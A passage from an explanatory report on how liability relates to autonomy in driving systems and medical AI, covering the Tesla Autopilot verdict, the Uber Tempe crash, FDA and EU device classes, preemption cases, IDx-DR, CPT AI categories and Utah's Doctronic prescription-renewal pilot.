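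Marketing seems to explain much of that. The victims' lead lawyer told the jury that Tesla's use of the word "Autopilot" showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Jurors also heard Musk's public claims about the system. Tesla later complained that this was unfair, but Judge Beth Bloom disagreed. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

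Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The states mainly argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If calculated on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would reduce the total to roughly $170 million.

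Business groups want the court to go further. WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) warns against using product liability law to make carmakers fit features that aren't standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. Florida legislators considered a bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March.

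The Level 2 label gave Tesla only partial protection. It supported the argument that McGee was the driver, and the jury evidently gave that argument a lot of weight. But American product liability law depends on defects and warnings, and a maker can't remove a defect by choosing an SAE level. A company that tells regulators one thing and customers another also creates evidence for the customers' lawyers. That evidence costs the company most in punitive damages, which is presumably why the appeal briefs concentrate on them.

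### The safety driver in Tempe

Arizona had welcomed Uber's test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away from her. The software kept reclassifying her and never predicted her path correctly, because Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the automation was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

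The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its safety drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing. A prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash.

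In San Francisco, Levandowski had argued that Uber's cars were no different from any other car because "highly trained vehicle operators" were monitoring them. On that reasoning, the operator's presence made the car non-autonomous. When one of the cars killed somebody, Arizona prosecuted its operator, Vasquez. She couldn't pass her criminal liability to Uber, though Uber could pay to cover its own civil liability.

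The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Koopman borrowed. She explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the crew to fly a plane whose behaviour they didn't understand. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

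Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, her main job was to watch the road, and she might well have prevented the crash if she had been doing so. She had much more control than the Air France crew. But the safety board criticised Uber for doing too little about the drift in attention that Koopman describes, so it would be wrong to blame only her. A company that can rely on the driver taking all the blame also has less reason to put a second person in the car.

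### Whom people blame

Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues tested how people divide this kind of blame in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020). They asked participants to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied which was human and which was a machine. In some stories, the primary driver was driving correctly and the secondary driver caused the death by intervening. In others, the primary driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake.

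When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that if jurors think the same way, verdicts will put too little pressure on carmakers to fix their software. They suggested that federal safety rules might have to provide that pressure.

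People aren't lenient towards machines in general, though. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found across two studies that participants blamed fully automated vehicles for crashes more than they blamed human drivers, however difficult the situation was. The two papers used different stories, so comparing them directly is risky. But they suggest that a maker may attract less blame when a human in the seat shares it, which would be a reason to keep one there even after the software could drive without help.

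The Tempe and Key Largo crashes both resemble the experiments' scenarios in which the human and the machine both fail. The Miami jury also assigned most of the fault to the human, as the experiments would predict, although McGee's foot on the accelerator could equally explain this. The punitive damages are harder to reconcile with the researchers' worry about lenient juries. One likely reason is that the jurors spent weeks learning what Tesla had told its customers, while participants in the experiments read a few lines about an unnamed car. A similar experiment could measure how much a system's name shifts blame from the driver to the manufacturer by calling it "Autopilot" for half the participants and "Assisted Driving" for the rest.

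## Medical device classes

Tesla chose Level 2 for its own software, and California's regulators accepted the choice. Medical device makers have less freedom to choose their products' class. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of device into one of three classes, and the European Union has a similar scheme with four. Both sort devices by how much harm they could do in their intended use, the purpose the maker claims for them. A device's class doesn't determine who pays when it injures a patient, but in the United States the route by which it reached the market can determine whether the patient may sue its maker.

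### Three classes and four routes to market

Congress created the American classes in 1976. According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the agency has since classified about 1,700 generic types of device. Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, including elastic bandages and examination gloves. Their makers must follow "general controls" such as labelling rules. Class II, which includes powered wheelchairs, adds "special controls" such as performance standards. Class III covers the riskiest devices, including pacemakers and replacement heart valves.

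| Route to market | Devices that use it | What the maker must show before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Most Class I types and some Class II types | Nothing, though the general controls still apply |
| 510(k) notification | Other Class I and II types | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale |
| De Novo request | New types of low or moderate risk, with no equivalent on sale | General controls, with special controls if needed, make it reasonably safe and effective |
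| Premarket approval | Class III | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

A new type of device starts in Class III by default, even if its risk is low. A successful De Novo request moves it to Class I or II, and the FDA then lets other makers compare their own devices to it in 510(k) notifications. The first company to get a new kind of diagnostic software through De Novo therefore makes the process easier for its competitors.

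The FDA can set different requirements for the same object depending on its intended use. A scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, but a maker may add a more specific claim, such as that the blade is for cutting the cornea. The FDA finds these claims on the label and in what salespeople tell customers. Like design intent in driving, intended use begins with what the maker says, but a device maker can't easily tell the regulator one thing and buyers another.

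A medical device's class depends on the risk it poses to the patient, not on its skill, its autonomy or who is liable when it fails. A mechanical heart valve opens and closes passively with the flow of blood, while a pacemaker monitors the heart and controls when to stimulate it, for years without supervision. Both are in Class III because the patient may die if either one fails. A pacemaker would still be in Class III if it made half as many mistakes, or if its maker had promised to pay for every failure. The three classes would remain even if Congress abolished damages claims.

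### Europe's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 divides devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers classify their own products using the regulation's rules. If a product is above Class I, an independent certifier called a notified body must check it before it goes on sale.

Rule 11 covers software. A program that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in Class IIa by default. It is in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in Class I. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving some software into lower classes.

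Under Rule 11, a company can't lower its software's class by having a doctor make the final decision, because the class depends on how much harm a bad decision could do. Having a doctor decide also doesn't stop the software from being a medical device. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program that checked prescriptions for drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device, even though it only informed the prescriber.

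Autonomy does matter in one of the European rules, Rule 22, which puts automated defibrillators and "closed loop" treatment systems in Class III because the machine's own diagnosis largely determines the treatment. Even this rule treats autonomy as a source of risk and leaves it to national law to decide who pays.

### Two patients and one manufacturer

The 1976 American statute forbids states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lawyers call this preemption, meaning that federal law displaces state law. Injured patients sue under state law, so courts had to decide whether a damages award counts as a state requirement. Two cases against Medtronic had opposite outcomes.

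Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker that failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. Medtronic had put the lead on the market through a 510(k) notification, which the FDA cleared within two months while warning that clearance did not endorse the lead's safety. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let her claims proceed. The FDA had compared the lead with older ones but had never required that particular design, so a jury that found the design defective wouldn't contradict any federal requirement.

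Charles Riegel was injured in 1996, when a Medtronic catheter burst in his coronary artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval two years earlier. His doctor had used it in a type of artery that the label warned against and inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the limit of eight. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal law blocked the family's claims over the catheter's design and label. The FDA had reviewed that specific design, and Medtronic couldn't make changes that affected safety without the agency's permission. A jury that demanded a safer catheter would be adding a requirement to those the FDA had set.

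Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, also thought that juries are badly placed to judge such devices, because they see the patient the device hurt but not the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, doubting that Congress had intended a law meant to protect patients to take away their right to compensation.

Both devices were in Class III, so the route to market made the difference. At the time of Lohr, most new Class III devices reached the market through 510(k). The FDA now normally requires premarket approval for them, so makers of devices in the highest class are usually protected from lawsuits. Makers can therefore face the fewest claims over the devices the FDA examines most closely.

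The court in Lohr's case cited an average review time of 1,200 hours for a premarket approval application and 20 hours for a 510(k), based on testimony from 1987. Shapiro (2015), in *Federal Courts Erroneously Continue to Claim that FDA Only Spends 20 Hours*, complains that judges still repeat the 20-hour figure. He asked the FDA for newer figures and it had none, so the current difference in review time is unclear.

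This result should trouble anyone hoping to classify AI systems by liability. In the American device classes, higher risk often means less liability for the maker, so a pacemaker's maker may answer for less than a wheelchair's. The pacemaker's maker submits to a demanding review and gets some protection from liability in return. But the patient didn't agree to that exchange, and she bears the loss if the FDA makes a mistake.

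### Where the protection stops

Premarket approval doesn't block every claim. A patient can still sue under a state rule that matches a federal one, for example if the factory made her catheter with thinner walls than the FDA had approved. Lawyers call these parallel claims. The Supreme Court didn't decide in Riegel's case what counts as a parallel claim, and the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012) describes lower courts as divided. This exception is narrow, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that patients can't sue a maker merely for deceiving the FDA.

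Riegel's case also did not change malpractice law. A patient can still sue a doctor who ignores the device's label, and that doctor may be the only defendant worth suing when the maker cannot be held liable.

A claim over a device with 510(k) clearance can still be blocked if the FDA has set specific requirements for that device, as it sometimes does for Class II. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court blocked a claim that a tampon maker's warnings were inadequate, because the FDA had prescribed those warnings in detail. Makers of De Novo devices could try the same argument if the special controls are specific enough.

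For now, few AI products get the stronger protection. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that more than 96% of AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k). A company can't simply opt into premarket approval for a Class II product, so this figure doesn't show that makers would rather risk lawsuits than go through that process.

European certification gives makers no comparable protection. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Boston Scientific pacemakers from a group with an unusually high risk of failure. It held that courts could treat every pacemaker in the group as defective without proof that the individual device had a fault, and that the maker could owe the cost of replacing them.

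### The decision-support exemption

Some medical software avoids the American classes altogether because the law doesn't count it as a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the federal device statute, which Congress added in 2016, exempts programs that help professionals make clinical decisions. A program must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
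2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

The first condition concerns only the program's input, so software that reads X-rays is a device even if radiologists check its work. The other conditions depend heavily on who makes the decision. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guide to how the agency interprets the statute, classifies software as a device if it advises patients directly. It also does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because the professional wouldn't have time to review the advice. For that reason, a program that searches records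 for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is a device.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how the program works, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in studies. The doctor should also see which facts about the patient the program relied on and which were missing. One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks depression treatments by their results in past studies. The program is a device because it doesn't give the doctor the full studies or identify the ones that best match her patient, even though the decision isn't urgent and she makes it herself.

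The FDA loosened its policy on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one answer instead of a list. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the old guidance imposed conditions that weren't in the statute. The FDA still holds that software giving a single answer fails the third statutory condition for exemption from device regulation. But it now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

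Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that this has the same effect for developers as an exemption, except that the FDA can change its mind. They also find it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment, and wonder whether it has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety.

The FDA's paired examples show that whether it regulates a program has little to do with the program's capability. The FDA will not regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same program if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that nobody knows how the FDA would treat the time frames in between.

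### One product, two versions

Suppose a company has trained a model to choose antibiotics for adults with pneumonia who aren't in immediate danger. The FDA's guidance includes similar examples. The model uses each patient's symptoms, test results, allergies and recent hospital stays.

The advising version shows a doctor a ranked list of antibiotics. It lists the relevant guideline beside each one, along with the patient facts it used and any that were missing. The doctor picks one and signs the order. This version probably meets all four conditions and so isn't a device. If the company shortened the list to one antibiotic, it would be relying on the FDA's promise not to enforce the rules.

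The deciding version runs the same model but sends the order straight to the pharmacy. It fails the third condition because it replaces the doctor's judgment, and the fourth because no professional reviews the choice, so it is a device. If nothing equivalent is on sale, the company will need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

A company that keeps the doctor doesn't have to give the FDA any evidence before selling the product, report injuries afterwards, or ask anyone before releasing a new version of the model. It also has a licensed and insured professional between its mistakes and the patient.

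Suppose the model overlooks a penicillin allergy mentioned in an old letter, and the patient has a severe reaction. With the advising version, the doctor is the obvious defendant, since a careful doctor asks about allergies. The patient may also sue the company, which can't rely on the Riegel ruling without FDA approval. The company will reply that it sold advice for a professional to check. American courts often hold that a drug or device maker has done its duty by warning the doctor, and the company would ask for the same treatment.

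In the deciding version, no doctor chose the drug, so the company loses its best argument. But if the product had premarket approval, the company could use the *Riegel* ruling to block a claim that it designed the model badly. The usual exception for products that differ from the approved design would rarely help the patient, because copies of a program are normally identical. The patient might only have a claim against the hospital for using the software carelessly. The most autonomous and most closely reviewed version could therefore leave the patient with the fewest parties to sue. This is an inference from a case about a catheter, and a court might treat software differently.

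Doctors may also review the software's recommendations less thoroughly than it appears. If a hospital gets 200 recommendations a day and a doctor spends five minutes on each, the reviews take almost 17 hours of doctors' time. At 30 seconds each, they take 100 minutes. Shorter reviews make the product far easier to sell, but half a minute is hardly enough for an independent review. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and says that some developers may need to test whether users can really review the advice. But under the statute, the exemption depends on what the software is intended to enable, and the maker of an exempt product needn't tell the FDA even if doctors accept 99% of its suggestions within seconds.

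To keep the exemption, the company can't advertise that its software replaces the doctor, because the advertisement would be evidence of a different intended use. The company benefits from disclaiming autonomy to regulators, as Tesla did in California, but it also has to disclaim it to customers. Some developers have instead sought authorisation for diagnostic AI that acts without a clinician.

### Autonomy as a second axis

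The FDA may start to consider autonomy more explicitly. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the FDA would assess risk along two axes: the consequence of relying on a wrong output, and what the software does. The second axis has four steps: the software informs without directing, directs an action, takes an action under a professional's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. The antibiotic program that advises would be on one of the first two steps, and the one that decides would be on the last.

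This would still be a risk scale. It would include autonomy because mistakes are more likely to reach the patient when there is less supervision. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how the two axes relate to Classes I to III, or which programs count as devices. The FDA's document is a discussion paper, not policy or draft policy. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

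The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for how safely these devices perform. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, which resembles the lowest-cost principle of the European Commission's expert group. The FDA could require developers to do more testing and monitoring of their products, but it couldn't by itself protect doctors from malpractice suits, because state law governs those suits.

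### The case for sorting by risk

The American classes exist partly because lawsuits had failed to keep patients safe. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, caused serious infections and several deaths. Thousands of women sued its maker, A. H. Robins, which filed for bankruptcy in 1985. A trust of about $2.5 billion paid the victims, but the money came years late and couldn't restore lost fertility.

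A regulator that reviews a device before sale can prevent injuries, even when the maker is a start-up that couldn't pay damages. It can also deal with harm that would never lead to a lawsuit. If the antibiotic program regularly picked the second-best drug, most patients would recover a few days late and never suspect the software, but a clinical study could detect the pattern.

Regulators can also consider a device's benefits, which a simple duty to pay for harm doesn't take into account. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a heart pump that the FDA authorised for children with few alternatives, even though less than half of those using it survived. A company that had to compensate the family after every death might never have sold the pump.

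Review works only if the regulator has time to do it. Congress expected the FDA to examine every Class III device, but by 1983 about 1,000 of the 1,100 introduced since 1976 had entered the market as "substantial equivalents" of older ones, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in Lohr's case. Her lawsuit at least allowed a court to examine a design that the FDA hadn't. Sorting by risk also requires a definite intended use, which a pacemaker has but an AI agent that both books flights and explains blood tests does not.

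## Medical AI whose developers accept liability

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices anything wrong. Early treatment can save the patient's sight, but an eye exam has to find the damage first. With IDx-DR, which its maker now calls LumineticsCore, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both retinas, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist, without a doctor checking the answer first. The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abramoff, has long argued that the maker should be liable for the software's performance.

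Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah, has also said it will accept liability. Its contract with patients is public, which makes it easier to see what such a promise covers.

### The IDx-DR trial

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through a De Novo request. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review.

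The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy, enrolled at primary care clinics. The software's operators had standardised training. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of the patients' eyes, including cross-sectional scans of the central retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers treated these grades as the correct answers.

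*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the software detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). The researchers had set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The sensitivity estimate is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The software could produce a result for 96.1% of patients.

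In the trial, 23.8% of participants had more than mild disease. If a clinic screened 1,000 similar patients, the software would miss about 30 of the 238 who had it and send about 70 of the others to a specialist unnecessarily. That may be far better than no examination, but the maker knows before the first sale that its product will miss some patients.

IDx-DR's regulatory class doesn't reflect its autonomy. As a De Novo device, it is in Class I or II in the United States, a lower class than a pacemaker's. In Europe it is in Class IIa, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. Much software that only informs a doctor's diagnosis is also in Class IIa.

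### Why the maker accepted liability

In an interview published by the American Medical Association (AMA), Abramoff argues that doctors are "rightfully" liable for their own medical decisions. But a family doctor who uses IDx-DR has outsourced the decision about the patient's eyes, often because she can't make it herself, so he thinks the AI's creator should be liable for it. Slides published by the telehealth organisation CalTRC (2024) apply the same principle to assistive AI, where the clinician makes the decision and is therefore liable.

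Imaging Technology News reported that the company also bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the maker as taking on liability by contract and calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional".

Abramoff's principle attaches liability to an existing tier of autonomy. IDx-DR would still diagnose patients without a doctor if its maker withdrew the promise to accept liability. But the promise makes the product easier to adopt, because a family doctor has little reason to buy software that makes decisions she can't check if she is liable for its mistakes.

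### Three billing categories

The AMA also maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that American doctors use to bill insurers. Since 2022, an appendix to CPT has sorted medical AI into three categories. AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* and the 2025 text of *Appendix S* define the categories by the work the machine does.

| Category | What the machine does | What the doctor does |
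|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects clinically relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions | Interprets the data |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful output | Interprets the output and writes a report |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches clinically meaningful conclusions independently | Nothing while the machine reaches its conclusion |

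A program that marks a spot on an X-ray is assistive, one that measures the spot is augmentative, and IDx-DR is autonomous. The CPT Editorial Panel approved more precise definitions of these categories in 2026 but kept the basic structure, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

These categories divide up work, much as the SAE levels do, but they don't determine who is liable. AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* quotes Dr. Frank, who co-chaired the group that wrote them, as saying that autonomous devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". A developer could cite that statement in court to argue that the physician is liable.

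The AMA has a separate policy on liability, which Abramoff says matches his company's position. *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, from IDx-DR's maker, Digital Diagnostics, says the policy distinguishes autonomous systems by "the responsibility to manage issues of liability". By this account, the AMA's policy comes close to defining the autonomous tier by liability, while its billing codes define it by the division of work. The policy doesn't bind courts or developers, and the AMA's members would benefit from it.

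### How payment rewards autonomy

A clinic can bill for an examination done entirely by software as a service it couldn't otherwise offer. When a doctor still has to interpret the image, an insurer already pays for her time and may see little reason to pay for the software too. Medicare and private insurers pay for autonomous AI, and Abramoff told the AMA that this "really helps with adoption". Insurers can also save money. AMA's *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way* put the price of an IDx-DR screening at $30 to $50, compared with $220 for one by a specialist.

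Liability, however, gives developers a reason not to claim autonomy. Suppose a developer earns an extra $15 per examination if its product counts as autonomous, and one examination in 20,000 leads to a successful claim for $200,000 (the figures are invented). Accepting liability costs the developer an average of $10 per examination, so it still gains $5 by claiming autonomy. If claims were twice as common, accepting liability would cost $20, and the developer would do better to sell the software as an aid to doctors.

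The developer profits most if it bills at the autonomous rate and leaves liability with the clinic, because it then keeps the whole $15. The definitions of the three categories don't prevent this, but an insurer could by paying the autonomous rate only when the developer has accepted liability in writing.

### Doctors who disagree with the machine

Doctors who use assistive AI face a different problem, because the software can make them look careless. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied this with mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how participants read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the other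 four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or weren't told how often it made mistakes.

The study had 1,334 participants, all American adults. When the AI had found an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable, according to AZmed, which sells AI for reading X-rays. Participants were more lenient when the AI had missed the abnormality too. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who knew the AI's error rates were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. This makes sense, because overruling an alarm looks much less careless if most of the alarms are false.

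A second experiment, with 282 participants, tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects how people judge a malpractice case. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the hypothetical case used. A radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and doctors gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it alone first and then again with the AI's result. Participants sided with the patient less often when she had read the scan twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off, since reading every scan twice takes longer.

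Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. But if the effect runs in the same direction there, an assistive product can increase a doctor's liability without increasing its developer's. The doctor then has a reason to agree with the AI even when she thinks it is wrong, which defeats the purpose of having her check it. She also has a reason to prefer a product like IDx-DR, whose maker has offered to accept liability for its decisions.

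### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's chatbot goes further than IDx-DR because it is meant to authorise treatment. Utah ordinarily allows only licensed professionals to do that. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which can be extended once by up to 12 months.

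The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the software renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the details against a national prescription network, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

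The agreement covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026). Most are routine treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that the state has since removed one drug, but it doesn't identify which.

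Doctors' supervision decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The signed agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean far more checking.

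The service launched in January 2026. During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The company had earlier advertised 99.2% agreement, but that figure came from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care cases, not prescription renewals.

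If the rate of agreement stayed the same, a doctor would object to about 90 of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended, and a 10% sample in the third phase would catch about nine of them. Many of these disagreements may not matter much, since the state found that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other and that the risks in disputed cases were generally mild. The state has begun an independent evaluation. About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

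Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but doesn't set a passing score. For a second company's pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce required more than 98% agreement before the next phase and more than 99% before the one after. If the two measures are comparable, Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both thresholds.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, mainly because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). They were still doing so in July, though the company expected to move to full automation soon (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). By October, Utah had added pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health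 systems had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

### What Doctronic's patients can claim

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told IT Brief UK that if a patient has problems, whether or not the AI caused them, "we will take the risk". Fortune (2026) reports that the company has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and, the company says, holds the AI to the same legal standard as a doctor.

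Even with an insurance policy, a court still has to decide whether Doctronic owes a patient what a prescribing doctor would. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked this out, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't settle who is liable if a patient is injured. It preserves every legal remedy the patient would otherwise have and makes Doctronic responsible for operating and monitoring the system. Doctronic must have adequate financial resources, but the agreement doesn't specify any insurance. It also requires Doctronic to cover claims against the two state bodies involved, though not claims against doctors.

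The agreement does protect some doctors from professional discipline, though not from lawsuits by patients. If a renewal names a Doctronic doctor who relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient, the state has promised not to discipline her merely for being the named prescriber. That seems fair, since she would otherwise be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision she had almost no control over.

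Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, are more cautious than Oskowitz. They limit the company's total liability for claims over Utah renewals to whatever its professional and technology insurance will pay, without stating the amount. They also exclude punitive and "consequential" damages, as far as the law allows. If a renewal error led to a stroke that left a patient unable to work, she might have to argue that her lost wages were a direct result of the error. She would probably have to do so before a private arbitrator, unless she had opted out of arbitration within 30 days of signing up or her claim was small enough for small claims court.

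A patient doesn't have to reimburse Doctronic for claims that arise from its own errors. She may have to if she knowingly gave false or seriously incomplete information, or broke the terms in another important way. Forgetting to mention a supplement shouldn't count as knowingly leaving it out, but Doctronic could still argue that her carelessness contributed to the harm.

Under the same terms, patients use Doctronic's free health chatbot at their own risk, must check its answers with a professional, and, at least under the contract, have no claim against the company over those answers. Doctronic therefore accepts liability for only one of two AI services that use similar technology. Sorting by liability would put them in different tiers, which a test of the underlying model might not do.

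Doctronic also describes the Utah service in two ways. Its *Prescription refills* tells patients that if everything checks out, the renewal "goes directly to your Utah pharmacy", but in its terms the company calls the service "physician-authorized". That label was accurate while doctors reviewed every renewal. If Doctronic keeps it during the third phase, when a doctor will see at most one renewal in ten, the label will look more like an attempt to keep a doctor between the company and its patients.

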